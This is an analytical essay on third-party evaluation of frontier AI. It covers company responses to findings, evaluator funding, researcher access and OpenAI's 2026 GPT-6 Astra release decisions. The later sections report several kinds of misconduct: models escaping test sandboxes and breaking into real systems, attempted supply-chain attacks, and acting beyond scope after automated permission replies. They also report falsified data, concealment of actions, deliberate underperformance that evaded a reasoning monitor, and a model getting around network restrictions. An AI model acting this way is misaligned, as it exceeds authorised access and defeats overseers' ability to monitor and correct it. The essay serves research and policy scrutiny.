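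To count as a response, a company's measure must be specific and in proportion to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company must also have documented the measure publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. Thanking the researchers and promising to look into the problem doesn't count, and neither does fixing the problem without telling anyone.

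Without the requirement for attribution, the researchers would have had to guess what had caused a change. For example, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 stricter biology filters after Mowshowitz questioned the ones on Opus 5, but it may have already planned the change.

The 86% is therefore the share of findings that companies did not respond to in public. They may have acted on some of these in private, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. If they privately dealt with half of the 154, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. If they dealt with none, they acted on 14%.

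Companies have reasons not to disclose how they respond to outside research. Describing a fix can show attackers where the weakness was, and crediting an outsider means admitting a fault. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes companies' secrecy about their products in use as an economically rational response to lawsuits and competition. When companies say nothing, though, outsiders can't tell whether they fixed a problem or ignored it.

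Some findings may not have justified a new safeguard. Outside tests have the same measurement problems as company tests, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's "very difficult" to make results apply beyond the settings tested. A company might have good evidence that a finding was wrong, but under the study's definition, even a convincing public rebuttal would count as no response because it isn't a mitigation.

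The Belfer Center researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### What companies do with criticism

Several cases described earlier ended in a change. OpenAI repaired SWE-bench after outsiders noticed some of its faults. Anthropic revised its first sabotage report several times while METR was reviewing it. LMArena disputed the criticism of its leaderboard but promised to mark some scores as provisional. Because it replied publicly, readers could see which points it accepted and which it rejected.

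These were all changes to tests, documents or rankings, so they probably wouldn't have met the Belfer Center's definition of a response. They also cost much less than a new safeguard or a delayed release. A company's willingness to correct a benchmark is weak evidence that it would restrict a product because of an outside finding.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about important capabilities and safeguards or add evidence for them, and to protect it against blind spots. A record of how the company responded would be most useful when an assessment finds a blind spot, because that requires the company to act, while confirming a claim rarely does.

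The company often also decides how serious a finding is. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind received the analyses, raw data and test materials from its outside testers, and its own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. A reader who sees only the company's rating can't tell whether the tester who found the problem would have rated it higher. The company's experts may still have rated the harms well, since they know the model best.

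### Who runs and funds the tests in system cards

Another way to measure engagement is to look at whose tests companies cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and the remaining 166 or so average about two per card.

The same outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some of these organisations received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

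Funders naturally specialise, so funding is likely to be more concentrated than chance would predict. This concentration makes outside testing fragile, though it doesn't prove that anyone softened a result. If one large donor lost interest, several evaluators could lose their income at once. If the main donors worry about the same few dangers, evaluators will have trouble paying for work on others. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss some ties.

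The 68% figure is a poor measure of how much companies use academic research, because companies can depend heavily on academic tools while running the tests themselves. University researchers built CVE-Bench, but OpenAI ran it on its own machines, so it would count as internal if evaluations were classified by who ran them. The same is true of SWE-bench.

Readers need to know how a company chose and paid its evaluators to judge their independence, but reports seldom include this information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they described the circumstances of a test, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. Selection and payment averaged 0.15, the lowest of any category. Only three reports, all from developers, had anything on it. The seven from METR, Apollo Research and the British institute scored zero.

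The average score for evaluators' access and resources was 0.35. These scores measure only reporting, so an evaluator with no conflict of interest would still get zero if it didn't say so. METR has since become much more open about its own position, but the companies still hold most of the power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper from November, attributes this to the companies' control of the data, the logs and access to the models.

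### Subjects that companies leave to outsiders

Companies and outsiders also study different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares them on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of them entirely from third parties. The version for a 2026 conference has 248 third-party sources.

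In the 2025 version, reviewers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A bare statement such as "We check for X" received 1, a benchmark result with little explanation received 2, and a result with enough detail to understand it received 3. Developers' release reports averaged 0.72, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

That comparison favors outside papers, because a release report got a zero for every subject it skipped, while an outside paper was in the sample because it had studied one of the subjects. The outside sample also included only peer-reviewed papers, leaderboards and a few other sources. A better comparison is between a company's newer reports and its older ones. Meta scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but 1 for Llama 4. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from between 1.38 and 2.25 in the last three quarters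 of 2022 to between 0.18 and 0.27 in the first three quarters of 2025.

Developers had therefore once published much of this information and then stopped. In interviews, one developer called the environment "a touchy subject" for companies that don't want to look bad. Another said companies often run such tests only when the tests help sell the product, directly affect the business, or are required by regulation. The interviews were few and anonymous, but they fit the timing better than the idea that nobody knew how to measure energy use.

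Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy the training took or what it paid its moderators. Only 12% of the release reports included any information on labour, and outside researchers had produced almost nothing on it either.

Reuel and colleagues excluded joint tests by groups such as METR and Apollo from their figures because those tests mostly concern other subjects, such as biological weapons. The figures therefore can't show whether companies neglect outside work on the dangers that usually determine whether a model is released.

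Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 research papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They excluded system cards. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. When several institutions contributed to a paper, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors from each.

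Company safety research was mostly about alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias came largely from universities. A keyword search found larger differences in some practical subjects than in others:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
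| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use, but universities don't seem to have done much better. Together, the practical subjects they searched for, including some not in the table, made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They estimated that only 15–35% of papers on testing dealt substantively with models in use, split roughly evenly between companies and universities. The data also predate the 2026 models.

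One study found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between companies and universities, although researchers often move from one to the other. Joint papers such as the checklist for agent benchmarks may therefore be less typical than their prominence suggests. Company papers still have a large influence on the field, averaging 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

### Whether academics use system cards and can repeat the tests

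Academics use system cards mostly as material to study. Researchers have graded the cards against STREAM, scored them for audit information and traced their funders, all to examine how companies report. The Evaluation Cards website records each published result as a claim with a link to its source and doesn't fill gaps with estimates.

A small group of people does much of this work. Anka Reuel of Stanford helped write Evaluation Cards, *Audit Cards* and the study of social impacts. Stephen Casper, the first author of the Belfer Center study, also worked on *Audit Cards* and on the paper that defined levels of access for evaluators. Their studies use different data but share assumptions about what good reporting looks like, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected teams would be.

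Fewer academics build directly on the results in system cards. Li and colleagues used tests from these cards to measure how well models recognise a test. Hong and colleagues chose models for their laboratory trial partly because of their scores on benchmarks that companies report.

Repeating a company's test is much harder. The cards Reed and colleagues examined left out sample questions and full details of elicitation, and Ghosh and colleagues found that basic settings were missing even for public benchmarks.

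If OpenAI had published only the SWE-bench Verified score that o3-mini got with internal tools, for example, an outsider trying to replicate it with the public harness would have got a much lower score. The outsider couldn't have told whether OpenAI had made a mistake, used better tools or tested a different version of the model.

AI companies could commit in their safety policies to letting others repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) grades these policies, including on replication by third parties. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 51% overall, almost three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve considerably by copying commitments their competitors have already made.

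### Testing a released model through its public interface

Most academics have the same access as customers. They can type prompts into an app or send them from their own software through an application programming interface (API). This is at best the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues define, and they get it after the company has decided to release the model.

The main difficulty for outside researchers is that customers get a model together with its safeguards, so refusals can hide its capabilities. Bowen and colleagues, who had to work around this problem, also found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, so researchers often couldn't find results without safeguards in a system card either.

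Results from one interface may not hold for another. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's own app can have protections that are missing when another business reaches the same model through the API. Outsiders also can't see the company's logs of real conversations or its internal incident reports, which would show how often a problem found in testing occurs in practice.

Given these limits, public testing can show that a safeguard is weak, but it's a poor way to show that a model is safe. If a researcher gets dangerous help from a model with an ordinary account, other people probably can too, and no unpublished evidence from the company would overturn that result. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

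In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares the safety of AI models. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to process, and records whether any of up to 15 attacks works. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that at least one attack worked in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron's result is strong evidence of a weakness, but Gemini's is reassuring only about attacks like the ones Gray Swan tried. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated.

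Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It published Nvidia's poor result even though the two companies are developing benchmarks together. Like academic researchers, Gray Swan can rank models but can't make a company respond.

### Legal protection and flaw reports

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour can get into trouble because their prompts resemble an attacker's. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviews the rules of seven large AI companies. It notes that a company can restrict a researcher's account, and that many companies block certain requests or limit their models' functions in ways that make problems harder to find. A researcher who loses an account partway through a study may be unable to finish it.

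The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they work in good faith and follow agreed rules. Many speakers supported this idea at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence in October 2024. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) compares AI with software security, where researchers already have reporting channels, some legal protection and payments for reporting flaws ("bug bounties").

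The comparison works best for flaws that can be reproduced and repaired. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that this is harder with AI. A model may give a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next, and it's often unclear what caused the harm. A company that receives a report can't always fix the problem by changing one line of code, or prove that the fix worked.

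Safe harbours also have to exclude people who only claim to be researchers. Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access to data on models in use. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. The proposal is based on American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions, protects them from being sued over reports made in good faith, and punishes misuse of the information. Outsiders could then check whether a problem occurs in real use, as well as test for it. This access would be much more intrusive for companies and their customers than testing alone, so it would need strong privacy protection.

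*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes tests that a company runs itself, tests it contracts out, and tests by people who are fully independent of it. It argues that policy debates focus too much on the first two kinds. Independent researchers are more numerous, have a wider range of expertise, and can react quickly to new problems, provided they publish or report flaws without waiting for peer review.

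Progress has been slow. In 2025, commenters on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) were still complaining about barriers to access and a lack of standards for outside evaluation. The promises companies made in September 2026 apply to auditors and evaluators they agree to work with, and don't protect a doctoral student who finds a flaw while using an ordinary account.

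A safe harbour wouldn't require a company to act on what the student found, either. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

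A company could give each serious report a public number and date, and later mark it as fixed, disputed or still under investigation. Even this modest step would remove much of the doubt about the 154 unanswered findings, because whoever does the next count could tell companies that acted quietly from those that did nothing. An outside evaluator could confirm each fix without publishing the details, and attackers would learn little from the list.

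## Release decisions of 2026 and the tests behind them

Companies seldom show publicly that they have acted on an outside finding, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI responded quickly to an accident in one of its own tests by pausing some training and strengthening its safeguards. It considered GPT-6 Astra better at hacking than any model it had released before, and released it in September with limits on hacking. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

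### Tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra was not involved in the break-in. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own hacking tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet.

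AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately switched on live internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed which systems were in and out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on. It created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, while Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Both counts could be right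 if some runs included more than one action.

Accidents like these are more likely in tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That is reassuring about customers' use of those products, but not about tests run without the safeguards.

Poor isolation can also distort an evaluation's results, because an agent that can reach outside systems may look for the answers there. A few days before its own incident, AISI had reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline throughout, partly to prevent shortcuts. This makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker has internet access.

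OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives the break-in and early evidence about Astra as separate reasons for stronger monitoring and containment.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

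- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when it has only a high-level goal.

The announcement rested on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders couldn't check the results. But OpenAI used this evidence only to justify precautions, as companies had done with biology ratings. Weak evidence was enough for that, because a false alarm would only have caused some delay. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, monitored every agent that ran on the model, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

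On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to get that rating. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, warns that this score may be too high because the model may have seen old flaws in training. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it used a different past flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

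OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. OpenAI allowed the experts to supervise for safety but not to give the model ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

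Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, ran its own tests, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. OpenAI's card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Outsiders can't repeat the browser and operating-system tests because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that might still have the flaws. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it makes Irregular's results the best independent check in the card, and those results are less alarming than OpenAI's own.

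### The release on 3 September

Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the case for release depended on the safeguards rather than on how well the model could hack. The safeguards had to stop customers from using that ability and stop the model from using it without being asked.

OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited who could use its advanced hacking skills. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers could use the hacking skills, and other vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

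OpenAI strengthened the safeguards it had used since GPT-5.3-Codex, including refusal training, classifiers that can block an answer, and limits on risky accounts. For Astra, it added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

The evidence on misuse was fairly broad. In a test with prompts written by AI attackers, Astra refused 91.5% of dangerous hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see more of how the safeguards responded than ordinary customers can. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

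The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was weaker. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave agents a very hard hacking task alongside a tempting target that was out of bounds. Sol went for that target in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra often seemed to recognise the tests, so Apollo didn't consider the low rates substantial evidence either way.

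OpenAI's system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which the company's Safety Advisory Group and leadership used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI kept the full report private because some details could help attackers, so readers can't follow the whole argument for release.

### AISI's test of unauthorised attacks

AISI tested Astra before the release and got a result that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The scenario drew on recent cases where models had attacked real open-source projects. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that would normally block this kind of attack.

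AISI published its report on 28 September. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the card, which may explain the difference. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the card's figure fell to 2 of 500 runs.

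Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. Both tests grew out of recent incidents, but they gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehavior without learning to avoid the other. AISI's result illustrates the caution OpenAI added to the card on 9 September, that an absence of failures in OpenAI's tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

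It's less clear how Astra would behave for a customer. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI couldn't tell how far this affected its actions. Models in earlier incidents had also described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted on real targets, so Astra's suspicion gives little reassurance about how it would act in a real environment. Astra often asked for permission, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead even when it recognised the reply as automated.

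AISI switched off classifiers that are active for customers, so its result counts more against OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" than against the release itself. OpenAI apparently knew about the problem at launch, since the card's list of later changes doesn't mention adding AISI's findings.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More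 Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the problem. The new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model may also continue when it should stop and ask.

The public evidence for this decision was a few statements to the press, without scores, and the news reports mention no outside check. The decision is still easier to defend than the release of GPT-6 Astra, because a model that conceals what it did in a test has directly shown a fault. OpenAI also gave up a major launch the day before its developer conference, so it had little reason to exaggerate the fault.

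Outsiders still can't tell how strict OpenAI's release standard was. GPT-6 Astra had met it despite AISI's result, so GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter in the meantime. On 20 September, another of OpenAI's unreleased models had got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models with tools until it had further precautions in place.

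### GPT-6.2 Astra and the December results

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The article covers the model's hacking skills and safeguards, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

On 1 December, AISI published both released models' results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 and $429 for GPT-6,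 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI listed many limits of the test. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models in effect began inside the network, though without login details. This time AISI had kept internet access off, so the mistake affected the score but nothing outside the simulation. On the other hand, AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could have improved the results.

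The British government's National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent improvements in defences. But it also warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards, with extra vetting for wider access. The reply is fair, but it means that Zero Energy can't show whether those stricter safeguards work.

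### How the evidence fits the four claims

A release decision relies on claims about the test, the tested system, the threshold and the risk. The evidence for them varies a great deal between OpenAI's judgements:

| Claim | GPT-6 Astra is Critical | Its safeguards are sufficient | GPT-6.1 Astra isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test measures the right thing | Good evidence, because recent flaws and real products reduce the worry about memorised answers | Good on jailbreaks, but tests of unauthorised attacks conflict | Unknown, because the two tests are unnamed |
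| The tested system resembles the released one | Only for vetted users, since most customers get stricter settings | Fairly well for red teaming, which included the safeguards | Hardly matters, since OpenAI released nothing |
| The score bears on the threshold | Partly, since few of the targets were fully hardened | Unclear, because leadership relied on a private report | Unclear, because the bar isn't public |
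| The threshold marks a real change in risk | Plausible, but serious incidents began below it | Depends on how hard attackers try and how fast OpenAI responds | Plausible, since an agent that hides its actions is hard to supervise |

The September evidence fits OpenAI's definition of Critical only loosely. The definition requires success against many hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The December results fit the other part of the definition better, because AISI gave the models only an objective and they worked out new techniques themselves. GPT-6 Astra was one of those models, so OpenAI was probably right to rate it Critical in September. The set-up error and the lack of human defenders still leave some doubt.

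The Hugging Face break-in complicates the claim about risk. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra, so the agents responsible ran on models below that level. Critical may still mark a large increase in the number of targets a model can break into, but a company can't assume that models below it are safe to run without strong containment.

### What a passed test is worth

An invented example can show how weak elicitation affects a decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and its test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 5% chance of being dangerous, since 40 of the 800 passing models are.

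If weak elicitation cuts detection to 50%, 100 dangerous models pass along with the same 760 safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 12% chance of being dangerous, more than double the earlier risk, although the company sees the same passing result.

Weak elicitation makes a failed test less informative, but by much less than it does a passed one. With good elicitation, 160 dangerous models and 40 safe ones would fail, so 80% of the models that fail are dangerous. With weak elicitation, about 71% still are. Imperfect tests can therefore be enough to justify shelving a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, but not enough to clear one for release.

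Safeguards can make up for a weak test. If safeguards failed to contain a dangerous model one time in five, regardless of how well the test worked, the 12% risk would fall to about 2%, which is lower than the 5% that the better test achieved without safeguards. But if the company had tested its safeguards just as poorly, and they actually failed half the time, the risk would be about 6%.

### Whether weak tests make a release unsound

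One objection to Astra's release is that OpenAI's evidence for its safeguards comes mostly from more tests. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, as in OpenAI's test, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Monitoring has weaknesses too. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the reasoning, but concedes that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or act too late. In the training incident of 20 September, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two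 and a half hours to stop the run.

The reply is that a company can decide reasonably without being certain about any one test or safeguard. An attacker who gets past Astra's refusals still faces the classifiers, and can lose their account after repeated attempts. Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons, so for biology OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers. A staged release also limits the riskiest abilities to a few users at first. Because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten the limits if something goes wrong. Withholding the model would also keep defenders from using it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

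A staged release provides useful evidence only if someone notices failures and can trace them to a model, which can be difficult. When AISI published its December results, the British government still hadn't announced who was behind an AI-assisted attack that had disrupted online benefits services for days. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards on any particular company's model had failed.

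The reply is fairly convincing for misuse. Several outside teams had attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI withheld the most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers, so the decision could be right even if the tests were quite inaccurate. The reply is less convincing for attacks that the model starts on its own, because OpenAI's and AISI's tests conflicted and the monitor that was supposed to catch mistakes had become less reliable. OpenAI knew that AISI was running follow-up experiments on this question. AISI published its report 25 days after the launch, so OpenAI could probably have had better evidence by waiting a few weeks.
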